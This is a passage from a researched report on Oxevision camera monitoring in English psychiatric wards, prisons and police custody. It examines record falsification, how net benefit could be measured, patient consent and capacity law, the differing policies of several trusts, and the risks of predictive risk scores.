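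Borton knew of concerns that staff were recording observations after they were supposed to have happened. The mothers of Elise Sebastian and another patient, Abbigail Smith, described failures in observation and falsified records in their evidence about their daughters' care. The CQC had rated the trust's children's wards inadequate and was very concerned about gaps in their observation records.

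Trent argued that the digital version of the observation record, which staff fill in on the Oxevision tablets, helps with this. The tablet prompts staff when a check is due and marks late entries, and managers can audit entries almost as they come in. One senior manager told him that she had spotted someone not doing their observations, and that the person had corrected it. Bunting thought the benefits of Oxevision were minimal but agreed that it leaves less scope for filling in records afterwards.

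This is a good argument for digital records, but a hospital could give staff tablets with the same prompts and time stamps without putting cameras in bedrooms. Trent also went too far in saying that staff cannot falsify the record. The time stamp shows only when someone tapped the screen, and a person in the office can do that on time without seeing the patient. A camera may even make this easier, since a quick look at the screen feels more honest than inventing an entry.

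### Counting the rescues as well as the deaths

In some of the 1,774 incidents that the company counts, an alert probably did bring a nurse to a patient in time. Chloe Cawston, who works for the Essex trust, thought the system was good for monitoring physical health and sleep but agreed that it should not replace in-person checks.

On the other side, Archibald could not see a direct link between Oxevision and better care for any of the patients in the cases she reviewed for the inquiry. But the inquiry investigates deaths, so a patient whom an alert saved is unlikely to be among them. A company collecting success stories has the opposite problem. Neither collection can show whether the system helped overall, because that depends on two numbers:

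net benefit = emergencies that staff reached sooner because of an alert − emergencies that they reached later because they relied on the camera

Suppose alerts on a group of wards bring staff to 15 emergencies sooner in a year. If staff also skip some visits because they have looked at the screen, and so reach five other patients too late, the system still helps on balance. If they reach 20 too late, it does more harm than good, but the company could list the same 15 rescues in either case.

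To estimate both numbers, a hospital would need to know:

- when each alert sounded, when someone reached the room, and what they found;
- whether an alert came before each emergency, and how long before;
- whether staff did each check in person or on a screen;
- the same facts about emergencies in rooms where the system was off.

The hospitals and the company each hold some of this information. The company sends managers at the Essex trust weekly and monthly usage reports, which count alerts and the time until someone reset them. That is not the same as the time until someone arrived. The trust also has its own incident forms. The Lampard Inquiry lists "stopped rooms" reports among its evidence from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys and from Leicestershire, which piloted the system and decided against it. If these reports record where monitoring was off, as the name suggests, they could help with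 the comparison.

Video of near misses is the hardest to recover. The company can extract clear video only if someone at the trust requests it within 24 hours, before the system deletes it. Staff are supposed to do this after a serious incident, but nobody has much reason to when a nurse ignored an alert and the patient was fine, or when a nurse came just in time to prevent serious harm. The surviving video will therefore mostly show serious incidents.

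Neither the company nor any trust seems to have published an analysis that joins these records. A trust could start without the company's help by having an observer on a ward like Ardleigh record, for one week, whether anyone went to the patient after each alert and what they found. That would cover more than 1,000 alerts and directly test whether staff being nearby could explain all the quick resets.

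## Consent from patients who cannot leave

A ward has to decide what to do when a patient does not want a camera in the bedroom. Under English law, detention does not settle this, because detaining people, treating them without consent and watching them without consent each need their own justification. A detained patient may also have capacity throughout.

### Why detention does not remove capacity

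Detention lets a hospital keep a patient on the ward and, within limits, treat their mental disorder, but it leaves many other decisions with the patient. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must assume that an adult has capacity until they can show otherwise. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test covers one decision at one time, so a patient may be unable to decide about medication on Monday but able to decide about a camera on Thursday. Making a choice that staff consider unwise does not prove that a patient lacks capacity.

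In 1993 an English judge ruled that Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, could not amputate a patient's gangrenous foot without his written consent. The man had paranoid schizophrenia and had refused the operation, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without it at 15%. He had delusions of a great medical career, but the judge found that he understood what his doctors had told him and had made a clear choice.

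Some detained patients have capacity to decide about their treatment, and some informal patients lack it. Gareth Owen and colleagues (2008) assessed 200 people admitted to psychiatric wards in London and found that about 86% of the detained patients and 39% of the informal patients lacked capacity. At these rates, on a ward with ten of each, one or two detained patients would have capacity and about four informal patients would not. A hospital that used legal status to decide whom to ask for consent would misjudge about five of the 20.

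The *Mental Health Act 1983* allows staff to give detained patients most treatment for mental disorder without consent, even if they have capacity. After three months, medication normally needs either the patient's consent or the approval of an independent doctor. This power would not have covered the amputation, because the man's foot condition was unrelated to his schizophrenia. An informal patient with capacity can refuse any treatment.

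### Treatment, observation or surveillance

A hospital could argue that a camera is part of a detained patient's treatment. The *Mental Health Act 1983* counts nursing as medical treatment, and courts have also counted care that supports the main treatment. The argument is weaker when the camera measures pulse and breathing to protect physical health.

Classing the camera as treatment for mental disorder also fits badly with how some trusts work. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not authorise treatment for mental disorder that the compulsory treatment rules already govern. RDaSH, a trust covering Rotherham, Doncaster and nearby areas, tells staff in its *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* to make a best-interests decision for any patient who lacks capacity, detained or informal. For detained patients, that instruction makes sense only if the camera is not treatment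 for mental disorder.

Hospitals can also describe the camera as observation. Courts have long accepted that the power to detain people includes some power to control them on the ward, so staff can check a detained patient every hour whether or not the patient agrees. But a nurse's check is brief, whereas the camera films day and night. Hospitals do not have this power over informal patients, so those with capacity ought to be able to refuse the camera.

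Much of the law on medical consent grew out of the rule that nobody may touch another person without permission. Cameras don't involve touch, so a patient who objects to one has to rely mainly on privacy and data protection law. The *Human Rights Act 1998* requires NHS trusts to respect the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A trust can interfere with this right only if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health, and the interference is proportionate to that aim. Genuine consent largely removes the need for this justification. Without consent, the trust has to justify the camera for the particular patient, which is difficult if it switches on every camera on the ward by default.

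Article 8 applies whatever the trust calls the camera. In *Munjaz v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that secluding a detained patient at Ashworth, another high-security hospital, interfered with his private life. It found no breach, partly because the hospital's policy made clear how staff could use seclusion. A trust with a clear camera policy might succeed in the same way, but its case would be weaker if staff ignored the policy or gave patients the wrong information.

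No published judgment seems to have settled how English law classifies bedroom cameras. The law on deprivation of liberty, which matters for informal patients who lack capacity, is also changing. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (November 2026) described a Sheffield judgment as the first detailed analysis of how the earlier AGNI case applies to medical treatment.

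### Whether consent can be valid on a locked ward

To consent to a bedroom camera, patients must understand what it does, including that it films continuously even though nurses see only short clips. RDaSH tells staff to explain what the system monitors, when it may compromise privacy, how long the trust keeps the data and how patients can ask for deletion where possible. Staff must understand the system themselves to explain it, but staff at Broadmoor wrongly reassured patients that the camera was not recording all the time. An internal trust report described in Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) found that some patients did not know about the cameras.

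Staff usually explain the system on admission, when the patient may be frightened, sedated or severely sleep-deprived. Consent given then means little unless staff ask again later. RDaSH requires senior clinicians to review each decision within 24 hours and the team to review it weekly, which gives patients a regular chance to change their minds.

Ensuring that consent is voluntary is harder, because the staff who ask for it also influence a patient's leave and discharge. Even without a threat, a patient who hopes to go home on Friday may agree to the camera to seem cooperative. Novara Media also reports accounts from staff and former patients that some people heard, incorrectly, that trust policy required filming.

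Whether an offer puts unfair pressure on a patient depends on what happens if they refuse. Suppose a patient needs hourly checks at night, and staff offer to do some of them by camera so that the patient can sleep. If the patient refuses and the hourly checks continue as before, the patient is no worse off. But if staff respond to the refusal by checking every 15 minutes instead, the offer was a threat. A ward could guard against this by writing down the patient's observation level, with reasons, before anyone mentions the camera.

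Managers can use consent rates as a rough check on whether patients feel free to refuse. If each patient on a 20-bed men's ward had a 76% chance of agreeing, as in the Coventry self-harm study, and decided independently, all 20 would agree only about one time in 240. Patients influence each other, so the real odds may differ, but if a ward records unanimous consent month after month, managers should find out how staff are asking.

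Patients also have to be able to refuse. RDaSH lets staff use the system on someone who refuses only if they have concerns about the person's capacity. That exception is legally sound, but it can lead staff to examine refusals more closely than agreements. Suppose staff offer the camera to 100 patients, 40 of whom lack capacity, and 70 agree. If patients with and without capacity agree at the same rate, 28 of the 70 who agree lack capacity, as do 12 of the 30 who refuse. Staff who assess only the patients who refuse might override those 12 refusals in the patients' best interests, and so monitor 82 people. They would never discover that 28 of the 82 had given invalid consent, or consider whether monitoring was in those patients' best interests. RDaSH requires an assessment whenever capacity is uncertain, but staff rarely doubt the capacity of a patient who agrees.

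The internal report that Novara Media describes found that, in most cases, the camera setting did not match the patient's consent decision. This happened even though staff can switch off monitoring in a single room, which should make consent simple to withdraw. A signed form is therefore poor evidence of whether the camera is on. To check, the trust would have to compare its consent records with the system's settings, room by room.

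### What best interests means for a camera

Under the best-interests test, staff must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings and beliefs, not only what clinicians think is safest. They must also consult people close to the patient where practical, and consider whether something less restrictive would work. If a patient's abuser once filmed her, a camera could be against her best interests even if it slightly reduced her risk of injury.

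The test also concerns the patient's own interests, not those of staff or other patients. South London and Maudsley used the system to monitor Patient A, a woman whose needs led the trust to house her alone in a unit. The trust made a best-interests decision without seeking her consent, and told the Lampard Inquiry that the system let staff monitor her health with less risk to themselves. Staff safety is a good reason for a hospital to want a camera, but it counts under this test only if the patient benefits too, for example by avoiding a physical struggle.

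*Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* (Wilkinson, 2026) summarises NHS England's guidance that, when a patient lacks capacity, staff should seek consent from a person with power of attorney or a court-appointed deputy, or from someone with parental responsibility if the patient is a child. Parental consent needs care on wards for teenagers, because the law presumes that a 16-year-old has capacity, and a parent who is terrified of losing a child may agree to almost anything.

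### What different trusts require

Trusts that use the same product have adopted very different rules. The main ones are as follows.

| Trust and setting | Is consent needed? | Exceptions and objections |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health, bedrooms | Yes | Staff can override a patient who lacks capacity if the camera is in their best interests |
| RDaSH, bedrooms | Yes | Best-interests decision for a patient who lacks capacity |
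| Essex, bedrooms, since 2026 | Yes | None, as Stop Oxevision describes the policy |
| North East London, bedrooms, from October 2023 | Usually | Staff could apparently also switch it on for an identified reason |
| North East London, seclusion | No | Always on |
| Oxford Health, seclusion | Usually | Staff can proceed without consent in limited circumstances |
| East London, seclusion | No standard process | Clinicians decide what to do about objections |
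| South London and Maudsley, seclusion, until 2022 | No | Patients could object |

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys has a narrower rule. Elspeth Devanney told the Lampard Inquiry in July 2026 that staff take overnight pulse and breathing readings from patients on hourly checks only if the patient can consent and agrees. The nurse stands outside the bedroom door with a tablet. Staff may also take readings remotely from patients in seclusion, or after emergency sedation, if they cannot take them by hand.

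North East London's rules changed the most. Its first procedure, for seclusion rooms, required staff to tell patients and their families about the system but did not require them to obtain or record consent. If a patient objected, the team would switch it off "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023 the procedure was on version 38, which made "off" the default outside seclusion rooms and the suites for people brought in by police. It told staff to turn the system on only "in response to identified and or with consent", a phrase that is missing a word. If the missing word was "risk", staff could still have monitored a patient who had refused.

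The trust's review in July 2025 found little evidence that consent had been "fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion", even though opt-in consent had been the written rule for 21 months. Eight of the 13 wards with bedroom cameras received them during that time. The review recommended ending bedroom use and phasing the system out of seclusion. A second paper, in January 2026, recommended keeping it in seclusion and the police suites to monitor vital signs, with stronger governance.

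Consent is hardest to obtain in seclusion, where hospitals also have the best case for monitoring without it. East London told the inquiry that secluded patients are often too unwell and distressed for a meaningful discussion, and that asking every time could delay monitoring or upset them further. Staff must already watch these patients closely, so a camera takes away less privacy than it would in an ordinary bedroom, and it can measure breathing without a nurse entering the room. But this case rests on necessity, and the hospital should have to make it for each patient. Oxford Health comes closer to doing so. Staff there can proceed without consent only if doctors find that the patient lacks capacity, the patient is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the whole team agrees. Patients who are too unwell to discuss the camera at first may be able to do so within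 hours.

### Miss B and the Essex audit

A patient whom the ombudsman's report calls Miss B became an inpatient at the Essex trust in 2021. According to Wilkinson, Miss B said that staff never asked for her consent and that the ward displayed no information about the system. Staff gave her contradictory answers about whether it was recording her, and refused to turn it off when she asked. She found it distressing to feel constantly watched.

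In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld her complaint. Williamson reports that the Ombudsman found the trust had failed to seek her consent, give her adequate information, switch off the camera when she asked or keep records explaining its use in her care. It concluded that the system had "exacerbated her feelings of anxiety, vulnerability and fear" and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologised.

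The ombudsman investigates poor service and does not set legal precedents, so its decision does not establish that monitoring without consent is always unlawful. But the trust failed at every stage of consent, and none of these failures depended on a difficult question about Miss B's capacity. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that other trusts could face similar complaints.

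The trust had already received a warning in a 2025 assurance review of consent for Oxevision by TIAA, an audit firm. The review, which the Lampard Inquiry lists among its evidence, gave only "limited assurance", according to Stop Oxevision. Auditors generally use that grade when they find significant weaknesses in an organisation's controls. After the ombudsman's decision, the trust carried out a "rapid review" that considered either pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. It kept the system running, switched to opt-in consent with "off" as the default, and commissioned a wider review.

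Opt-in consent would have helped Miss B if staff had followed it, but it would not by itself have corrected the contradictory information. North East London's experience suggests that a trust also has to check whether patients understood and felt free to say no.

### What happens to the data afterwards

Agreeing to be monitored by camera is different from agreeing to how a hospital or company may later use the data. RDaSH asks patients for consent to monitoring, but its legal basis for processing the data is its public task and the provision of health care, rather than consent. If a patient withdraws consent, the monitoring stops, but the trust may keep the data it has already collected and use it for direct care, patient safety, safeguarding, incident review, audit and legal duties.

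Hospitals have sensible reasons to keep data recorded before a patient withdraws consent. For example, they could not investigate an assault if the attacker could delete the footage. But staff should tell patients beforehand that withdrawing consent will not delete earlier data. Under data protection law, patients can also object to processing that relies on a public task as its legal basis, and the trust must then show compelling grounds to continue. Few patients are likely to know this unless an advocate tells them.

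Training software is not among the uses that RDaSH lists. A company that wanted identifiable data for this purpose would need its own legal justification, and the patient's agreement to night checks would not provide one. These rules do not cover properly anonymised data, but blurring a video does not necessarily anonymise it, since someone at the hospital may be able to identify the patient from the room and the time. According to Williamson, the data regulator was investigating in 2026 how LIO collects and keeps patient data and who can see it.

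Patients in England can opt out of the use of their confidential information for research and planning. Researchers worry that opt-outs distort the data, and this worry is reasonable on psychiatric wards. The Ontario test of PRIME had too few Black patients to show reliably how well the model worked for them, and refusals would have reduced their number further. But people who distrust a hospital because it detained them have good reason to refuse, and using their records anyway would not make them trust it more.

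The timing of consent matters more for training a model on patient data than for most other uses of the data. A hospital can delete a patient's file, but removing that patient's influence from a model usually means retraining it without their data. An honest request would tell patients who profits and that they can withdraw their data only until training begins. Someone outside the clinical team should make the request once the patient is well enough to consider it, perhaps after discharge.

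### Scores that patients never see

Hospitals can argue that scoring a patient's records needs no consent, because doctors do not ask permission to read the notes and form an opinion. This is partly convincing, since staff have to judge risk somehow and a patient cannot reasonably forbid them to think about it.

Patients usually know that doctors form opinions about them, and can ask what they are, but they may have no idea that software has compared them with thousands of other people. They told staff things to get help, without knowing that a remark about feeling hopeless might raise a risk score. If patients come to believe that such remarks lose them their leave, they will stop making them, and both the nurses and the software will have less information.

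A workable rule would be to tell every patient that the hospital uses a score, what it predicts and how often it is wrong, and to let them see their own. The hospital would also have to tell patients who fill in questionnaires, like those Kyron and colleagues used, that their answers may feed a prediction. Consent would then matter most for what staff do in response to the score, because a detained patient may not be able to decline closer observation. Data protection law has additional safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but they usually don't cover a score that a nurse considers before acting, even if the nurse nearly always follows it.

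### Opt-in rules, advance choices and advocates

Keeping the cameras off by default is the easiest remedy. Staff then have to ask for consent, whereas an opt-out rule requires a frightened patient to confront them. Some patients will have no camera monitoring in their first week, when some inpatient suicides happen, but ordinary observation continues and staff can increase it. Most patients in the Coventry study agreed when staff asked, so most rooms could still have a camera under an opt-in rule.

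Patients could also decide in advance. Someone who has been on a ward before may know that a camera would make them more paranoid, or that being woken by a torch makes them worse. The *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for advance choice documents, in which people record such preferences while they are well, though clinicians will still be able to depart from them. A statement made at home, months before a crisis, largely avoids the pressure patients face when asked for consent on the ward. It cannot help people on their first admission, and it would have to be as specific as "no cameras", because "keep me safe" could be used to argue for or against them.

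Independent advocates can explain the system, attend the discussion and challenge a decision. Because they do not control patients' leave, they are better placed than nurses to find out whether a patient really agrees. RDaSH tells staff to help patients get access to an advocate. Advocates are rarely there in the middle of the night, so this safeguard works best if the camera stays off until the patient has had a chance to speak to one.

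These remedies depend on the hospital offering an alternative to patients who refuse. If refusing the camera means being neglected, even fully informed patients have a poor choice. RDaSH requires the clinical team to consider other monitoring and support when a patient says no. A trust could check whether patients who refuse are neglected by comparing how much time staff spend with them and with patients who agreed.

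### Whether consent can justify an unproven tool

Harger argues that "consent is not a cure-all". She told Williamson that patients can give meaningful consent only to something clinically justified and properly explained, and that asking them becomes a formality if there is no good reason to film people all day. LIO replied that unmonitored bedrooms put vulnerable patients at immediate risk, and that its system had flagged more than 1,300 incidents related to self-harm on the Essex wards. Like the company's other counts, this figure does not measure how many injuries the system prevented.

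People can consent to unproven treatments in clinical trials, where they should be told that nobody knows whether the treatment works. An ethics committee has also reviewed the risks, and researchers collect the results to find out. A ward that tells patients the camera will keep them safe offers none of these safeguards. Its patients would be agreeing to monitoring because of a benefit that studies have not established, so their consent would be poorly informed however carefully staff recorded it.

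Harger's objection is weaker when the patient wants something other than protection from self-harm. A woman who cannot sleep because of hourly checks can try a camera for two nights to see whether she sleeps better, without needing a randomised trial, and can then change her mind. But she gains only if the camera replaces some of the visits, as it can for patients on hourly checks at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys. RDaSH tells staff that the system can reduce disturbance at night and also that it should never replace checks in person. If staff follow the second instruction strictly, she will have the camera and the checks will still wake her.

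## Prisons, police custody and other locked places

Oxehealth, which makes Oxevision, promoted its technology for cells as well as hospital wards. In 2016 it planned to show the technology in a demonstration police cell at a London security fair, according to its *Revolution in safer custody*. Its partner, the South Korean camera company Hanwha Techwin, offered the joint system to "police, mental health institutions and prisons". Oxehealth's *Broadmoor study validates remote camera monitoring of patient vital signs* announced an early trial at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, and gave a combined figure of 85,000 for people in British secure hospitals and prisons.

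The argument for using Oxehealth's system in cells was much like the later argument for using it on wards. Officers check a prisoner at night by opening a hatch in the cell door and turning on the light, which disturbs the prisoner's sleep, according to The Engineer's *Oxehealth acknowledged for unobtrusive patient monitoring system*. The company was more open about staffing then than it has been since. In *Shaking Up the Prison System*, it promised to monitor vulnerable prisoners "where overstretched staff can't". It later denied that the product is a way to cut staff. The denial could still be true, because a prison with too few officers can add cameras without dismissing anyone.

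### What the prisons inspectorate found

According to NSUN (2025), the chief inspector of prisons for England and Wales found in 2023 that routine use of the technology was "intrusive and unnecessary". This objection to routine use does not rule out a camera in the cell of one person at particular risk.

NSUN does not name the place inspected or report what its managers did next. It may not have been a prison, because the inspectorate also visits young offender institutions, immigration removal centres, court cells and military detention, as Taylor (2024), then chief inspector, explained in a public lecture. NSUN suspects that some detention centres and secure children's homes use the system, but private companies run them and do not have to answer freedom of information requests. The public may therefore depend on inspectors to find out whether these places use it.

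The inspectors' finding is hard to apply to wards without knowing what kind of place they inspected. If it was an immigration centre, they were judging cameras in the rooms of people held for reasons unrelated to illness, and cameras that are unnecessary there might still be necessary in psychiatric intensive care. Their judgement that the cameras were "intrusive" applies more easily to a ward, since a patient undressing in a bedroom has at least as strong a claim to privacy as a detainee.

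### Cameras in police cells

Devon and Cornwall Police installed the system in 2019, the first force in the country to do so. By August 2023 some cells in four of its six custody centres had the cameras (Devon and Cornwall Police, 2023). The cameras can alert staff to possible self-harm, according to The Post's *High tech cameras in custody cells could save lives*. Staff assess each detainee on arrival, with advice from a health professional if one is available, and then decide whether to use a monitored cell. The force's medical provider had advised that the cameras would most help people who are drunk, dependent on alcohol or at risk of self-harm, or who have serious heart disease.

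That is more selective than a ward where every bedroom camera is on by default. But four years after installation, the force had not assessed how the system affected different groups, and had no policy it could release and no leaflet for detainees. The signs said only that CCTV was operating.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, was piloting the system in one custody suite in July 2024. It had no notices telling detainees about the system, and planned to consider equality only if it went ahead with it. The force refused to release its data protection assessment, its policy or any documents about earlier trials, saying they were commercially sensitive.

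Police cells are probably the best setting for a camera that measures breathing, because the main danger is often that a drunk person quietly stops breathing during the night. The code of practice for police detention in England and Wales still requires staff to visit anyone who seems drunk or drugged at least every half hour and get a response from them. Staff need a response because a head injury can look like drunkenness, and a person with a bleed on the brain may have a normal pulse while becoming impossible to wake.

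The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, tested an older life-signs monitor made for police cells. Its report, *Life Signs Monitoring system tested in police stations and custody cells* (2014), found that moving curtains, fans, running water, flying insects and sometimes larger objects outside the cell could hide the fact that a prisoner had stopped moving. The monitor was a different product from Oxevision, so the results don't show that Oxevision has the same fault, but they do show why a maker's test in a still, empty room is not enough.

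### Prediction, video and phone calls in prisons

In July 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice announced software to predict violence in prisons. It would use details such as a prisoner's age and past violence in custody, and officers could then step in or move someone before a fight. The announcement included no accuracy figures.

Figures from one prison show how hard it is to predict violence against staff. Oakwood, a men's prison in Staffordshire with about 2,100 prisoners, recorded 91 such incidents in 2024-25, according to *Unacceptable waits for secure mental health beds continue at HMP Oakwood* (2025), by the Independent Monitoring Boards, whose volunteers monitor prisons. If a different prisoner was responsible for each incident, a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% would correctly flag about 55 people over the year and wrongly flag about 200, so roughly one flag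 in five would be right. If it made a new prediction each week, it would wrongly flag about 210 people a week and correctly flag about one. Including violence between prisoners would raise the base rate, and with it the share of flags that are correct.

There is better evidence on the errors of an older tool, the Offender Assessment System, which staff across England and Wales use to judge how likely people are to reoffend. Research the ministry published in 2015 found that the tool predicted violent reoffending less accurately for Black and mixed-ethnicity people than for white people. Its scores predict crime after release, so the gap may differ in size for violence inside prison.

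Prisons elsewhere have concentrated on video. In 2019 Hong Kong's prison service announced trials of software that detects unusual behaviour such as self-harm, along with wristbands that track heart rate. Singapore's prison service has tested software that alerts officers to fights. Hanwha Vision, formerly Hanwha Techwin, now offers prisons AI analysis of sound as well as video, according to its sales page *Prisons*. There seem to be no published figures on how many of these systems' alarms are false. If the software raised one false alarm per cell per month, a prison with 500 cells would get about 16 a day.

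In the United States, some prisons and jails use software such as Verus, from LEO Technologies, to transcribe prisoners' phone calls and search the text for signs of drug dealing, planned violence or suicide. The transcripts can be wrong. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems in 2020 and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to decide which words are suspicious, and an innocent caller may use the same slang as a drug dealer.

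Call recording can also capture conversations that the law protects. In 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, reported that leaked records from Securus, a large prison phone company, included at least 14,000 recorded calls between prisoners and lawyers. *Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry* raises a similar worry that ward patients who know a camera is on may not speak openly to a visiting relative or lawyer. Oxevision records no sound, but a frightened patient may not know or believe that.

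### How wards differ from cells

The UK National Preventive Mechanism, the network of bodies that monitor detention under a UN treaty against torture, groups prisons, police custody and secure mental health hospitals together in its *NPM Reporting Dashboard Glossary* (2025). The glossary also notes that a prison can sometimes serve as a "place of safety" for someone in a mental health crisis. The table compares the usual position in England.

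| | Police custody | Prison | Psychiatric ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating a suspected crime | Punishment, public protection or waiting for trial | Assessment and treatment |
| Length | Usually up to 24 hours | Set by a court, usually with a release date | Often weeks, sometimes years |
| Review | By a police officer, after 6 hours and then every 9 | Parole hearings for some prisoners | By the clinician, and by a tribunal |
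| Privacy | Cell with CCTV | Cell, often shared | Bedroom, usually single |
| Response to a high score | Closer checks | Move to another wing, closer watching or segregation | Closer observation, less leave or longer detention |
| Main inspector | Police inspectorate | Prisons inspectorate | CQC |

A violence score can make a prisoner's life much worse, but it usually cannot change the release date of someone serving a fixed sentence. In hospital, a forecast of harm is part of the legal reason for detaining a patient. An equally accurate score can therefore lead to a greater loss of liberty on a ward than in a prison. Prisoners who need the parole board's approval for release are closer to patients in this respect.

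The duty to protect life is much the same in each place. In 2008 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that a hospital must do what it reasonably can to protect a detained patient when staff know, or ought to know, that the patient is at real and immediate risk of suicide. The case was against a predecessor of the Essex trust. Prisons already had a similar duty. A high risk score could later be used as evidence that staff ought to have known, so hospitals and prisons have a reason to restrict people who are flagged, even when most flags are wrong.

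Prisoners also keep some right to privacy in their cells. In *Gorlov v Russia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that constant filming of prisoners in their cells breached their right to private life, because Russian law did not regulate it clearly enough. In 2004 the court had rejected a complaint from a Dutch prisoner accused of murdering a politician. The authorities had filmed the prisoner for months to keep him alive and in custody until his trial. Their reasons were specific to him, and hospitals would likewise need reasons specific to a patient to film that patient without consent.

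English prison law also requires an individual decision. Rule 50A of the Prison Rules lets a governor place a prisoner under constant camera observation in a cell if this is proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as health or security. The Ministry of Justice tells prisons to site cameras so that they capture only the intended area.

### Forensic hospitals

Forensic hospitals share features of prisons and wards, because their patients are there for treatment but many have committed serious offences. If a court has imposed a restriction order, the doctor needs the Justice Secretary's agreement to discharge the patient, although a tribunal can do so without it. A forecast of violence can therefore affect both a patient's care and their release, as it can for prisoners seeking parole.

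These hospitals also have a history of monitoring that ordinary wards lack. In 2001 a judge upheld Ashworth's policy of monitoring a random 10% of patients' phone calls. Staff have time to listen to only some calls, but software could check every call at little extra cost. A hospital that adopted the American method would need a new justification, because the judge approved monitoring only a sample of calls.

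Most of the Broadmoor patients in the interview study described earlier accepted the cameras, but this is weak evidence that patients on acute wards would. Some of the Broadmoor patients may have been comparing the cameras with being watched through a hatch in a cell door, whereas someone who has never been locked up is more likely to compare them with the privacy of a bedroom at home.

Delays in moving prisoners to hospital could also affect their later risk scores. The Independent Monitoring Boards (2024) surveyed more than 30 men's prisons about prisoners with mental health needs held in segregation, apart from other prisoners. Some were waiting for a bed in a secure hospital. At Oakwood in 2024-25, every transfer to a secure mental health unit took longer than the 28-day limit, and some people waited in segregation without extra mental health support. If someone becomes more disturbed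 there and hits an officer, the incident may go into their record and raise a later violence score, which would partly reflect how long the prison left them untreated.

### Locked dementia units

On dementia units, the main danger is often a fall rather than an attack or a suicide attempt. Suppose each of 24 patients gets out of bed twice a night and the unit has one night-time fall a week. If staff were alerted every time a patient left bed, only about one alert in 336 would come before a fall. That many false alarms would be a serious problem on an acute ward, but on a dementia unit many of the staff visits would be useful anyway, because a confused 85-year-old who gets up at three in the morning probably needs help to find the toilet.

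Frequent falls also make the benefit easier to measure, and randomised trials of simpler alarms have been discouraging. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) studied 16 units of an American hospital, with nearly 28,000 patients, and found that using many more bed alarms did not significantly reduce falls. Opinder Sahota and colleagues (2014) tested bed and chair sensors with 1,839 patients on wards for older people in Nottingham and also found no significant reduction. A patient can fall in the few seconds before a nurse arrives. These trials are a good reason to doubt the 48% reduction at Coventry until someone runs a trial of the cameras, but they do not rule it out, because they studied general hospital patients and a camera gives staff more information than a pressure pad.

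Even if cameras prevent no falls, they could shorten the time a patient spends on the floor. Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to call for help or use a buzzer, and the next routine check could be an hour away.

Consent is harder to obtain because many patients lack capacity and will not regain it, so best-interests decisions depend heavily on relatives. A daughter may know that her father worries about burglars and would be terrified by a voice or a light in the corner, or that he has always hated being fussed over. But monitoring is easier to justify than on an acute ward, since an alert normally leads to help rather than to restraint or a longer detention.

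### Whether success in prisons would justify use in hospitals

Bedroom cameras were tried more widely on hospital wards than in custody, so they don't fit the argument that hospitals can safely adopt what has already worked in custody. By 2024, half of England's mental health trusts had used the system, while the Metropolitan Police was still running a pilot. The person who wrote to the force believed that it had funded an evaluation of the company's software at a custody centre in Wood Green in 2015 or 2016, but the force neither confirmed this nor released any results. There also seem to be no published results from prisons that could have justified using the cameras on wards.

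Good results from cells would answer only some of the questions about using the camera on wards. A camera that can measure breathing under a blanket in a cell can probably do so in a bedroom with similar lighting. But a study of people who go home the next morning cannot show whether the camera makes someone with psychosis worse over six weeks. The evidence on ordinary surveillance cameras is also a reason for caution. Morris cites a 2020 review of 16 articles, which found that the evidence did not support using video for security in psychiatric settings, although it might help with night-time checks that would otherwise disturb sleep.

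### Whether cameras make hospitals more like prisons

Opponents argue that the cameras bring prison methods into places of treatment. North East London's use of Oxevision fits that argument. According to the Lampard Inquiry, the trust began with a pilot in June 2021 in the seclusion suite of a men's intensive care unit, the kind of room most like a cell, and less than two years later it was putting the system in ordinary bedrooms.

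An informal patient who had committed no crime could have had less protection from a bedroom camera than a convicted prisoner had. A prison governor has to decide that constant filming in a cell is necessary for a particular prisoner, while many hospital trusts filmed every patient unless someone objected.

The argument is weaker when patients choose the camera. Wards already have locked doors and staff who look in at night, so a patient who would rather be checked silently by camera than by torchlight may find the ward less like a prison with the camera on. But patients can stay on a ward much longer than most people spend in a police cell. Stop Oxevision points out that the system is used in some hospital units for autistic people and people with learning disabilities, where patients may stay for months or years. A patient who agreed to the camera on the first night may feel differently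 after a year.

### Lessons about scores and consent

A risk score may stay in use after the circumstances that produced it have changed. A violence score based on two years in an overcrowded prison may poorly predict how the same person will behave on a quiet ward with treatment. The Dutch violence models lost accuracy when moved between two hospitals, and a move from prison to hospital is a bigger change. If a patient arrives with a prison score, hospital staff should treat it as a reason to ask what happened in prison, and stop using it once they know the patient.

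Morris describes a 2012 study of more than 8,700 American veterans with a substance use disorder whose records carried a flag for suicide risk. In the year after the flag, they had more than twice as many days with mental health visits as in the year before, and 54% more days in hospital for a psychiatric disorder. Some of them had probably become more ill, which is why staff added the flag. The study did not record how many of the hospital stays were involuntary, so it cannot show whether the flags led to more help or more coercion.

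Weak consent is a problem in both settings. Devon and Cornwall Police had no leaflet about its cameras, and some hospitals did little better. An earlier policy at RDaSH told staff to record a patient's or relative's objection but not to act on it "at this stage", according to Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings*. The trust has since required consent. Police have a better reason not to wait for consent, because a detainee may be too drunk to discuss a camera and will often leave within a day. Ward staff usually have more time and can ask a patient again on later days.

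## Who can check, challenge or stop a system

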